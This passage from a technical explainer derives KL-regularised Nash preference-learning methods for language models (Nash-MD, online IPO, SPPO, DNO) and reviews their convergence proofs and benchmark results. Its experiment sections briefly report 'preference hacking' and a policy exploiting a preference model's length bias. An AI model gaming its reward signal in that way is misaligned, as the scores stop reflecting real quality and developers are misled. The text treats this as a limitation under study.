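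The KL divergence is never negative, so P_τ(π\* ≻ π) is at least one half for every π. Moving the penalties to the other side turns this into a statement about actual win rates:

P(π\* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + τKL(π\* ‖ π_ref) − τKL(π ‖ π_ref)

The guarantee is weaker than the Nash policy's. The regularised policy beats the starting model, for which the last term is zero, and wins at least half the time against any policy at least as close to the starting model. A policy further from the starting model may beat the regularised policy.

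In the running example, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C more narrowly beats A, a uniform π_ref gives these equilibria:

| τ | A | B | C | win rate of a rival that always answers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.313 | 56.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.485 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 53.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.444 | 0.144 | 0.413 | 50.2% |
| no penalty | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 50.0% |

At τ = 1 the policy stays close to uniform and nearly matches the IPO solution for a uniform μ, since the opponent is also nearly uniform. At τ = 0.1 the probability of C is about 15 per cent under IPO but about 31 per cent at the equilibrium, because the opponent now often chooses A, which C beats.

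The guarantee holds in this example. Always answering A has a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.10, from the uniform policy, while π\* at τ = 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.06. π\* is therefore guaranteed to win at least 39.6 per cent of comparisons with the policy that always answers A, and it actually wins 46.8 per cent. For long texts, the guaranteed win rate can fall below zero, which makes the guarantee useless. For example, a policy that always writes one particular summary, to which π_ref gives a probability of e^(−100), has a KL divergence of 100. Even at τ = 0.008, the last term then subtracts 0.8 from a guarantee that starts at 0.5.

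### What the penalty does

In RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score accurately. It plays the same role in the preference game, but it also has a few other effects that are easy to confuse with this one.

The KL penalty makes the target policy unique. Suppose two responses are paraphrases that do equally well against everything else. Without the penalty, if a Nash policy uses them at all, any split of probability between them also gives an equilibrium. The penalised equilibrium divides that probability in the same ratio as π_ref.

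The penalty also stabilises learning. Two players who keep responding to each other tend to go round in cycles, and the penalty pulls both towards a fixed point. It is unclear how strong the penalty must be for a neural network. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied self-play for policies with trainable parameters, where the objective is no longer concave. Their convergence proof for plain self-play requires τ to exceed a threshold that depends on the network. They don't know whether the threshold is necessary or an artefact of the proof, but in their small experiments the distance from equilibrium didn't always shrink during training when τ was small.

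Munos and colleagues justify the KL penalty by concern about the preference model's reliability. The model is likely to be more accurate on responses similar to those in its training data, which π_ref may have generated. They also want to stay near a policy already known to be safe. The penalty uses distance from π_ref as a proxy for unreliability instead of measuring accuracy directly, and this proxy works less well when another model generated the responses in the training data.

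The penalty has these benefits, but it also changes the target. The policy in the second row of the table solves the penalised game exactly, so more training would not stop a rival from beating it 53.2 per cent of the time. Lowering τ brings the solution closer to the Nash policy but weakens the penalty's other effects.

### Nash-MD and mirror descent

The "MD" stands for mirror descent, an optimisation method from the 1980s. Ordinary gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient to the current values. If those values are probabilities, some may become negative, and they may no longer add up to one. Mirror descent replaces the usual notion of distance with one that suits the problem, here the KL divergence. If g(y) is the gradient for response y, the next policy is the one that maximises

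η · E[g(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_t)

where π writes y and η is the step size. This is the penalised reward objective again, with the current policy π_t as the reference and a penalty weight of 1/η. The solution is π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(ηg(y)), so each step multiplies the probabilities, and they stay positive.

In the preference game, the simplest version has the policy play against itself. The gradient of the penalised payoff is then P(y ≻ π_t) − τ log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)), apart from a constant that cancels. Putting this into the update and collecting the powers of π_t gives

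π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_t))

This is online mirror descent, called "online" because the opponent, and therefore the objective, changes at every step. The first two factors form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, which multiplies their probabilities instead of averaging them. If the two policies are weighted equally, a response with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 gets √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 before normalisation, and a response with zero probability under either policy gets zero.

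Nash-MD makes one change, which is to use the mixture as the opponent as well:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(ηP(y ≻ m_t))

The policy thus trains against a version of itself that has moved part of the way back to the starting model. Munos and colleagues prove that every step satisfies

KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π\* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The step removes a fraction ητ of the remaining distance to the equilibrium and adds an error of at most 2η². The proof combines two inequalities. One bounds the effect of mixing:

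KL(π\* ‖ m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π\* ‖ π_t) + ητ · [KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref)]

The other is a standard bound for a mirror-descent step that starts at m_t:

KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π\* ‖ m_t) + η · [1/2 − P(π\* ≻ m_t)] + 2η²

When we substitute the first into the second, the two penalties and the win rate combine into η · [1/2 − P_τ(π\* ≻ m_t)]. This term is never positive, because π\* is the equilibrium, so we can drop it to get the result. The penalty in the mixing inequality belongs to m_t, so we need a win rate with m_t as the opponent to form P_τ. The same argument fails for online mirror descent because its win rate is against π_t.

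With a constant step size, the 2η² term would stop the bound from reaching zero, so Munos and colleagues let the steps shrink, with η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)). Suppose that the distance after t steps is at most 8/(τ²(t + 1)). The one-step inequality then bounds the next distance by

8/(τ²(t + 2)) · [t/(t + 1) + 1/(t + 2)]

The bracket is less than 1, so the pattern continues, and after T steps

KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

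This is last-iterate convergence. The usual theory of online mirror descent guarantees convergence only for the average of all the policies from training, and the latest policy may keep circling the equilibrium. The two copies of a learner in the dueling-bandits work had the same limitation. Averaging is inconvenient with language models because it requires storing every past policy and sampling from all of them, while Nash-MD needs only the current model and the starting one.

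The contrast between Nash-MD and online mirror descent is smaller than it may seem. Munos and colleagues mention a method for multi-turn conversations that uses the online mirror descent update in the penalised game, and its latest policy also converges. However, its speed depends on the smallest non-zero probability that π_ref gives to any response, which is extremely small for whole texts. The constant in Nash-MD's bound doesn't contain that probability.

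The bound does contain 1/τ², which makes it very loose. In the running example at τ = 0.1, the first step size is 10, so ητ is 1 and the first mixture is π_ref. One step therefore gives the IPO solution from the previous section. After five steps, the policy answers A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.58, 0.18 and 0.24, and its KL divergence from the equilibrium is about 0.02. The bound is still 133, and would take about 80,000 steps to fall to 0.01. The theorem is good evidence that the algorithm converges to the equilibrium, but it is little help in deciding when to stop. Later algorithms have better rates. For example, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves linear convergence, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, though each step requires two updates, only one of which is kept.

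### A version for language models

The theorem assumes a policy that stores a separate probability for every response and updates them all exactly. For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient and call the result Nash-MD-PG. For a random prompt x, the current policy writes a response y and the opponent writes a response y'. The preference model compares the two, and the parameters move in the direction

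∇log π(y | x) · [P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

The gradient in front points towards making y more likely, and the bracketed term sets the size and sign of the step. A response that beats its opponent gains probability unless the policy already generates it much more often than π_ref does. Subtracting 1/2 reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. No gradient passes through the opponent. If people are available to judge new responses, their choices, scored 1 or 0, can replace the preference model.

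The opponent is again a geometric mixture, but developers now set its weight β on the reference policy independently of τ and η. The policy plays against itself at β = 0 and trains to beat the fixed starting model at β = 1, which is the IPO objective with μ = π_ref. Each update takes a single gradient step, whereas a more faithful version would take many steps against a frozen mixture before recomputing it.

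Keeping β constant also moves the end point. The mixture in the tabular algorithm approaches the current policy as the steps shrink, but a constant β stops that from happening. Calandriello and colleagues worked out where training then comes to rest, with m for the mixture at that point:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ)

The trained policy π is the best reply to the mixture m, so it differs from the equilibrium, which is the best reply to itself. The mixture formed from this π satisfies m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((1 − β)P(y ≻ m)/τ), which is the equilibrium condition for a penalty weight of τ/(1 − β). The mixture is therefore the regularised Nash policy of a game with a slightly heavier penalty, but developers keep π and use m only as the opponent in training. In the running example with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.25, the trained policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.520, 0.203 and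 0.277, compared with 0.485, 0.208 and 0.308 at the equilibrium. The difference is small here, and Munos and colleagues suggest reducing β during training as a possible remedy.

Sampling from the mixture is hard because normalising it over whole responses would require a sum over all possible texts. Nash-MD-PG instead generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, mixing the two models' logits at each step and sampling from the result. This gives a different distribution, because the true mixture favours openings after which the two models would continue in similar ways, and a token-by-token mixture can't take those continuations into account. Munos and colleagues leave open how large the difference is. The method is also slow, because both models have to run for every token of the opponent's response. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their tests on language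 models for this reason, estimating about a thousand GPU-hours per configuration with the implementation they had.

A second algorithm, Nash-EMA-PG, instead trains the policy against a model whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's past parameters. This comes from fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. Averaging a neural network's parameters isn't the same as averaging its behaviour, but it requires only one extra copy of the model.

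### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these opponents on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. Each policy started as a 770-million-parameter model that had already learned to summarise from examples, and trained for a further 10,000 steps. All the game-based runs used τ = 0.008. The baseline was ordinary RLHF with the reward model and τ = 0.05, the best of five values tried.

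PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, so the sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points. The table shows the share of comparisons each Nash-MD-PG policy won.

| β | against the starting model | against the RLHF baseline | against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
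| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (starting model) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The policy trained with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the comparison. Munos and colleagues conclude that training against a mixture works better than training against either the current policy (self-play) or the starting model alone. The evidence against using the starting model alone is strong, since performance falls steadily once β goes above 0.5. The advantage over self-play is less certain. The win rate against the baseline drops from 59.8 to 51.9 per cent between β = 0.125 and 0.25, then rises to 56.1. Sampling error is too small to account for this, and the theory gives no reason to expect it, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs, and some of the lead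 at β = 0.125 may be luck.

Oddly, the policy trained only against the starting model beat that model less often than any of the other policies did. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that the policy exploited quirks of the preference model when compared with that particular opponent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the policy was also far from the optimum of its own training objective, the training preference model's score against the starting model with the penalty included. It got 0.933 on that measure, while self-play got 0.981 and the β = 0.125 policy got 0.986. The policy may have stopped learning because its opponent was fixed and much weaker. Once nearly every response wins, the comparisons no longer separate a good summary from a better one.

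The moving-average opponents did no better than the baseline. The four versions tested had win rates of 32 to 51 per cent against it.

Munos and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence that their approach is better than RLHF. The two approaches relied on different learned models, and the preference model was slightly more accurate. At its best, it agreed with about 78 per cent of held-out human judgments, compared with 76 per cent for the reward model. The team also used the same settings for all the game-based methods and didn't try hard to tune any of them. A further limitation is that no human judged the final summaries. The experiment also showed little sign of preference cycles, the problem that motivates the theory. One policy beat all the others, and the win rates contain no cycle larger than the sampling error.

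Calandriello and colleagues later ran a more careful comparison on news summaries, tuning τ and β for each method and repeating the best settings with three random seeds. Nash-MD-PG beat the RLHF baseline in 72.9 per cent of comparisons, but the online version of IPO beat Nash-MD-PG in 62.1 per cent. Online DPO beat the baseline in 72.7 per cent, almost the same as Nash-MD-PG, so much of the gain probably came from something other than the search for an equilibrium. The new methods all learned from a pairwise preference model, while the baseline learned from a reward model. The selection also favoured the new methods, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the baseline by its results against the starting model after 10,000 steps, then chose the version of every other method, from up to 30,000 steps, that did best against that baseline.

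### How much a preference model depends on its data

In the running example, the fitted reward changed with the mix of responses in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever Bradley–Terry doesn't fit the preferences exactly, some change in the mix will change the fitted reward. The proof uses the balance condition from the first section, under which the fitted reward correctly predicts each response's average win rate. Suppose the fit gets the contest between y and y' wrong. Errors in y's other contests must then cancel this error in the average. If y' becomes more common in the data, the errors no longer cancel, so the reward has to change.

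Given unlimited data, a pairwise model would learn the same table of probabilities from any mix of A, B and C, because it has no such averages to balance, and so the equilibrium wouldn't change. Munos and colleagues expect this to help developers who collect comparisons in several rounds, because those developers can keep adding to one preference model, whereas a reward fitted to the old responses goes out of date.

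With finite data, preferences between rarely compared responses are hard to estimate. If A and B each make up 10 per cent of the responses, only 2 per cent of randomly drawn pairs compare A with B. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons would then contain about 200 such pairs, and the estimated probability that A beats B would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is accurate enough when there are only three responses. With real text, hardly any pair occurs twice, so the network must estimate most preferences from similar comparisons, and its errors depend on the data. The summarisation experiment doesn't show how large these errors are, since both models trained on the same comparisons and nobody varied the source of the responses.

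Solving the game can require broader data than learning a scalar reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) considers developers who have only a fixed set of comparisons and want the unpenalised Nash policy. When Bradley–Terry holds, the data only need to cover the responses of the policy they hope to find, but this isn't enough for general preferences. The proof constructs two sets of preferences that such data can't distinguish. Whatever policy an algorithm picks, its expected duality gap is at least 1/8 under at least one of them. On the paper's scale, this means that some rival wins about 53 per cent of comparisons on average. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because developers need to know how the policy fares against every rival, including those whose responses are missing from the data.

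The penalty makes the equilibrium depend on the starting model, π_ref. Suppose π_ref in the running example answers C 80 per cent of the time, and A and B 10 per cent each. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy then answers A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.198, 0.310 and 0.492, and a rival that always answers B beats it 58.8 per cent of the time. With the same preferences but a uniform starting model, the probabilities are about 0.485, 0.208 and 0.308. π_ref is often also the model that wrote the comparison data. When it is, changing the model still changes the result, even if the preference model is perfect, so the penalty brings back some of the dependence that the preference model removes.

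## 2024: training one policy against its own samples

Training a policy against itself is simpler than training it against Nash-MD's mixture, and the β = 0 runs of the summarisation experiment already did this. Four teams developed the idea between January and May 2024. One proved that a single learner can find the Nash policy by playing against itself. The other three turned self-play into losses nearly as easy to use as DPO.

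### Why one learner is enough

The dueling-bandits method trains two copies of a learner against each other. With language models, this means keeping two large networks in memory and updating each in response to the other, which is known to be unstable. In January 2024, Swamy and colleagues showed that the second copy is unnecessary.

Suppose that in round t the first player uses policy p_t and the second uses q_t. The first player would win with probability P(π ≻ q_t) if it switched to some policy π, and the second would win with probability P(π ≻ p_t) if it switched to π instead. When p_t and q_t are the same, these probabilities are equal for every π. Two players that start from the same policy and follow the same update rule therefore make the same change in every round and stay identical, so one policy can play both sides.

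We can also check the guarantee for one learner directly. Call its policies π_1, …, π_T. A no-regret learner is one whose average win rate falls short of the best fixed policy's, against the same opponents, by at most some ε that shrinks to zero as T grows. Here the opponent in round t is π_t itself, so the learner's win rate is exactly one half in every round. No fixed policy can then have averaged more than 1/2 + ε against π_1, …, π_T. Let π̄ be the average policy, which picks one of the T policies at random each time it answers. For every π,

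P(π ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + ε

so π̄ is approximately a Nash policy. The proof uses only antisymmetry, so preference cycles cause no difficulty. It covers only π̄, however, and the last policy, π_T, may never settle down.

For a single response to a prompt, the usual no-regret learner is the multiplicative-weights update, also called Hedge:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_t))

This is online mirror descent from the previous section with τ set to zero. Swamy and colleagues bound the error of the average policy by 8H√(log|A|/T), on a scale where a win counts +1 and a loss −1. H is the number of steps in a task and |A| the number of actions available at each step. For a response of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 660 million rounds. They also prove a faster rate, roughly 1/T, for cases where one policy beats all the others by a clear margin. The language-model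 experiments below ran for three to six rounds, so neither rate is very relevant to them.

### Win rates as rewards

Swamy and colleagues call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). In practice, the policy produces a batch of samples, a preference model or a person compares them, and each sample's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise this reward.

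Unlike a fixed reward, the reward for a given response changes as the policy changes. In the running example, when the policy nearly always answers A, the rewards are about 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. If the policy moves to answering C, the rewards become 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, so training now favors B.

The experiments used simulated robots and other control tasks, not language models, and each sample was a whole trajectory of movements. Since these tasks have no prompt, Swamy and colleagues could keep a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories and compare each new one with the queue. A language model needs several new responses to each prompt, so the method takes more computation there. The baseline used the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward model that the team kept retraining on new comparisons.

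Two experiments had preference cycles. In the first, three simulated populations each ranked three options consistently, but their pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO's average policy came very close to the Nash policy for many population sizes, while the baseline always ended up choosing a single option. In the second, a four-legged robot walked on a plane, and each final position lost to positions slightly further round a circle. The policy kept changing during training, so that the robot's final position swept round the circle, but the average over training looked like the equilibrium.

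SPO's results were mixed when the preferences had no cycles. When a true reward determined every comparison, SPO learned at least as efficiently as the baseline in some environments. When the team randomly flipped some of the labels, SPO did about as well as the baseline in some environments and noticeably worse in others, probably because a reward model averages out noise over many comparisons. Human labels are noisy too, so this weakness matters for language models unless a learned preference model averages out the noise.

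SPO clearly outperformed the baseline on a task where the robot had to collect as much reward as possible but stay under a limit in the last quarter of the episode. The baseline's reward model scored each moment separately, so it could hardly represent that rule. Reward models for language score the whole response, so this advantage may not carry over to language models.

### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues arrived at self-play by modifying IPO, which trains on pairs of responses from a fixed behaviour policy μ. In online IPO, the current policy generates both responses and a preference model labels them. The loss is otherwise unchanged, and no gradient passes through the sampling.

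This small change turns the optimum of IPO into the regularised Nash policy. Suppose training has come to rest at a policy π, so that the gradient is zero. The pairs at that moment come from π, so the loss is the ordinary IPO loss with μ = π. For a policy that stores a separate probability for every response, the gradient of that loss is zero only at the IPO solution. Putting π in place of μ in that solution gives

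π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

This is the equilibrium condition of the penalised game, and only one policy satisfies it.

The path to that point is also the path of self-play. Write f(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and h for f(y) − f(y'). Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on one pair is

h² − (1/τ) · (2P(y ≻ y') − 1) · h + constant

We then take the gradient and average over independent y and y' from π. The cross terms vanish because ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π, and what remains is

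−(4/τ) · E[∇log π(y) · (P(y ≻ π) − τf(y))]

Apart from the factor in front, the expectation is the gradient of P(π ≻ π') − τKL(π ‖ π_ref) with the opponent π' frozen at the current policy. Gradient descent on the online IPO loss is therefore gradient ascent in the penalised game, even for neural networks. Each online IPO update changes the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which is one advantage over Nash-MD-PG with β = 0. Calandriello and colleagues show that this reduces gradient noise under a condition on the policy and the preference model.

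They also propose IPO-MD, which draws both responses from Nash-MD's geometric mixture of the current policy and π_ref. It reduces to online IPO when the mixture puts no weight on π_ref, and to IPO against a fixed opponent when all the weight is on π_ref. For the same τ and mixing weight, IPO-MD converges to the same policy as Nash-MD-PG, the best reply to the mixture. Their updates differ before then because Nash-MD-PG averages its gradient over responses from the policy, while IPO-MD averages over responses from the mixture.

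Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to the policy's own samples, has a different stationary point from online IPO. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the stationary points match only if the preference between the responses is exactly even.

Much of this difference comes from the same fourfold difference in scale as between the offline losses. In the running example, online DPO at τ = 0.4 settles on a policy that gives every answer a probability within about 0.001 of the one it has under the regularised Nash policy for τ = 0.1. So online DPO can also come close to an equilibrium in a preference cycle, although it still has no finite optimum when one response always wins.

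In the news-summarisation comparison, online IPO beat online DPO 60.8 per cent of the time and IPO-MD beat it 60.0 per cent, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.8 percentage points across pairs of training runs. Online IPO and IPO-MD were indistinguishable, at 51.5 to 48.5, so the mixture brought no benefit here.

Calandriello and colleagues conclude that these two methods come closer to a Nash policy than the others. Beating four rivals is weak evidence of that, because no rival at all should beat a Nash policy. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG share a resting point when their settings are equal, but the team's best settings were τ = 1 for IPO-MD and τ = 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG.

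### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, started from the multiplicative-weights update. Their method has the same full name as SPO, but they developed it independently and call it SPPO. Taking logs of the update gives, for every response,

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = ηP(y ≻ π_t) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO and IPO get rid of such a constant by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. SPPO keeps the equation for a single response, replaces log Z with η/2, and fits the result by least squares:

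(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η(P̂(y) − 1/2))²

Here P̂(y) is the average win rate of y against K samples from π_t. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and one that wins more should become more likely.

SPPO gives each response its own target because a pairwise loss controls only the gap between winner and loser. Training can widen that gap by making both less likely, as long as the loser falls further, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that DPO barely raises the winner's probability. If a single pair has a certain winner and each response's win rate comes from that comparison alone, SPPO's target log-ratios are η/2 for the winner and −η/2 for the loser.

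The constant η/2 is harder to justify. It is the correct value of log Z when preferences among a very large number of responses are like coin flips, so that each response wins about half the time. If the responses have a strict order, log Z is log((e^η − 1)/η), which is about 0.54η at η = 1 but almost η at η = 1,000. The experiments used η = 1,000, which gives a response with a win rate of 0.6 a target log-ratio of 100. No update can reach this target if the response has a probability above e^(−100), because its new probability would have to exceed 1.

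Training therefore doesn't solve the regression, and the loss works more like a policy gradient. At the start of a round, when π equals π_t, its gradient is

−2η · E[∇log π(y) · (P̂(y) − 1/2)]

A step against this gradient raises the win rate over π_t, and the learning rate and length of training determine how far the policy moves. Wu and colleagues point out the connection and describe the constant as a baseline that needn't be exact. Their convergence theorem, however, assumes that every round solves the regression with the true Z and that η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Under these assumptions, the duality gap of the average policy also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

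The main experiment started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues split about 60,000 prompts into three parts, one for each round. The model wrote five responses to every prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Training used only the highest- and lowest-ranked of the five.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's own answers. A regression adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Wu and colleagues also ran repeated rounds of DPO and IPO with the same prompts and preference model.

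| | start | round 1 | round 2 | round 3 | average characters after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |
| DPO | 17.11% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 17.11% | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |

With any of the three losses, most of the gain comes in the first round, where their results differ by only about one point. SPPO's advantage is that it keeps improving in later rounds. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.92 to 38.77 per cent. Sampling 16 answers from the Mistral model before this training and selecting the best with PairRM gave only 22.45 per cent, so training helped more than selection alone.

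It is less clear how much of SPPO's lead over DPO comes from the loss. Snorkel, a publicly released model also trained with three rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct with PairRM, reached 26.39 per cent. That is 4.1 points above the other DPO model after three rounds and only 2.1 points below SPPO, though Snorkel's answers were much longer, averaging 2,736 characters. Estimating win rates from many samples also mattered little. Using only the chosen winner and loser (K = 2) gave 28.26 per cent after three rounds, almost the same as K = 5.

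PairRM ranked the third-round IPO model above the third-round SPPO model, but GPT-4-Turbo ranked them in the opposite order. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, SPPO's average rose from 65.74 to 66.40, while DPO's fell to 64.52, mostly because it did worse on school mathematics problems.

### DNO

At Microsoft Research, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, also approximated the multiplicative-weights update, but they cancelled log Z by comparing two responses. Write w_t(y) for P(y ≻ π_t), and let

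d(y, y') = (1/η) · [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y'))]

The exact update satisfies d(y, y') = w_t(y) − w_t(y') for every pair. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) puts both sides through the logistic function and fits one to the other with a cross-entropy loss:

−z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d), where z = σ(w_t(y) − w_t(y'))

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = z, which happens when d equals the difference in win rates. The logistic function only measures the error here and does not imply a Bradley–Terry model. Because this is a regression, the two responses can come from anywhere, including a stronger model. Rosset and colleagues prove that the squared error of one update shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N pairs, with a constant that depends on how well the pairs cover the new policy's responses.

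A single label can replace the difference in win rates in IPO, but it can't replace z, because the labels for a pair average to P(y ≻ y'). That probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, while z always lies between 0.27 and 0.73 because win rates lie between 0 and 1. The regression therefore needs good estimates of two win rates for every pair, and these are expensive.

The practical version avoids estimating them. In each round:

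- The current policy writes five responses to every prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo, the "teacher", supplies a sixth.
- GPT-4-Turbo looks at the responses side by side and scores them on a six-point scale.
- A response can be a winner only if it scores 5 or 6. The loser has to score at least two points less, or one point less if the winner is the policy's own response.
- The policy trains on these pairs with z set to 1.

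With z = 1 the second term disappears and the loss is −log σ(d), which is the DPO loss with π_t as the reference policy and 1/η as the penalty weight. To justify setting z to 1, Rosset and colleagues observe that multiplying d and the difference in win rates by the same constant leaves the exact solution unchanged. A large constant brings z close to 1 when the difference is large, so they discard pairs with a small margin. At exactly z = 1, however, the loss has no finite target for d and no longer depends on how much better the winner was. As with DPO, something else has to limit how far the policy moves, and the team trains for at most one pass over the new pairs.

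The scores also rule out preference cycles, the feature that motivated the theory, because each response to a prompt gets a single number. Rosset and colleagues describe GPT-4-Turbo as a best-effort general preference model because it compares candidates with one another. Its scores show some sign of this, since the teacher's average fell from 4.99 to 4.59 as the policy's responses improved. But a scalar reward could have produced every label in each batch of pairs for a prompt.

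The team started from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and again used about 60,000 prompts in three rounds. They compared several ways of choosing the pairs, with these results on AlpacaEval 2:

| training | win rate | length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | 6.99% | 10.76% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 18.22% | 19.49% |
| SPIN: teacher always labelled the winner | 16.13% | 16.18% |
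| DNO, only pairs the teacher won | 19.21% | 21.61% |
| DNO | 24.97% | 22.59% |
| one pass over all of DNO's pairs, from the starting model | 18.28% | 18.58% |
| DNO, ten times as many prompts, six rounds | 34.38% | 33.05% |

Rosset and colleagues consider it essential that the policy also learns from pairs in which its answer beats the teacher's. By the third round, these made up 64 per cent of the new pairs. The raw win rate was 24.97 per cent with such pairs and 19.21 per cent without them, but adjusting for length shrinks the difference to one point, so much of the apparent benefit came from longer answers. The evidence for collecting new samples in every round is stronger. Training from the start on the same pairs, shuffled together, lowered the win rate by four points even after the length adjustment.

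GPT-4-Turbo was the teacher and annotator, and also the opponent and judge in the benchmark. Other tests were less favourable. In the largest run, the average score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions, rose only from 6.88 to 6.97. In the three-round run, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 63.5 to 54.2 per cent, although the average over six reasoning tests rose slightly. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), an empirical study of DNO, is discussed later with the other tests of the benchmark gains.

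### Fixed and moving anchors

The methods differ in what the KL penalty holds the policy close to, here called the anchor:

| method | opponent | anchor of the KL penalty | labels needed | policy covered by the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | the policy's own recent samples | previous policy | comparisons of each sample with several others | average |
| Online IPO | current policy | π_ref | one comparison per pair of new samples | final, if training settles |
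| IPO-MD | mixture of current policy and π_ref | π_ref | one comparison per pair from the mixture | final, if training settles |
| SPPO | policy at the start of the round | policy at the start of the round | each response's win rate against K samples | average |
| DNO, regression | policy at the start of the round | policy at the start of the round | win rates of both responses in a pair | average |
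| DNO, practical version | policy at the start of the round, and the teacher | policy at the start of the round | a clear winner and loser | none |

In online IPO and IPO-MD the anchor never moves, so the penalty keeps the end point near the starting model. In the other methods, the anchor moves along with the policy, and the penalty limits only the size of each step. We can see the difference by multiplying T exact multiplicative-weights updates together, starting from π_1 = π_ref:

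π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(ηT · P(y ≻ π̄))

This is the IPO solution with the average of all past policies as the opponent and a penalty weight of 1/(ηT) after T rounds. With η = 0.1, the penalty weight is 1 after ten rounds and 0.1 after a hundred. The number of rounds therefore controls the penalty weight, as τ does in IPO. Nothing in the objective keeps the policy near text that the preference model can judge accurately, so developers have to stop training before the policy moves too far from it.

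A moving anchor does give one guarantee about individual policies. The exact update maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t), and π_t itself scores one half on this objective, so

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

Each policy beats the one before it, which Rosset and colleagues call monotonic improvement. With cyclic preferences, this may not be progress. Suppose B is preferred to C, A to B, and C to A. If the first policy always answers C, the second B, the third A, and the fourth C again, each beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first.

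The average policy avoids this problem, but Rosset and colleagues consider it unrealistic to deploy. The practical versions of SPO and DNO instead return whichever policy did best on validation data, and neither convergence proof covers that choice.

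## Making the final policy converge (from 2024)

The convergence proofs for SPO, SPPO and DNO cover only the average policy. But developers usually deploy the last policy, which can be far from a Nash policy when preferences form a cycle. From 2024, several groups changed the self-play update so that the last policy would converge too.

### Why self-play spirals outwards

The basic multiplicative-weights update is π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(ηP(y ≻ π_t)). Suppose the Nash policy π\* gives every response some probability, as it does in the running example. Every response then wins exactly half of its comparisons against π\*, because π\* would have no reason to include one that won less often. If we take logs of the update and average under π\*, we get

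KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π\* ‖ π_t) = log E[exp(η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))]

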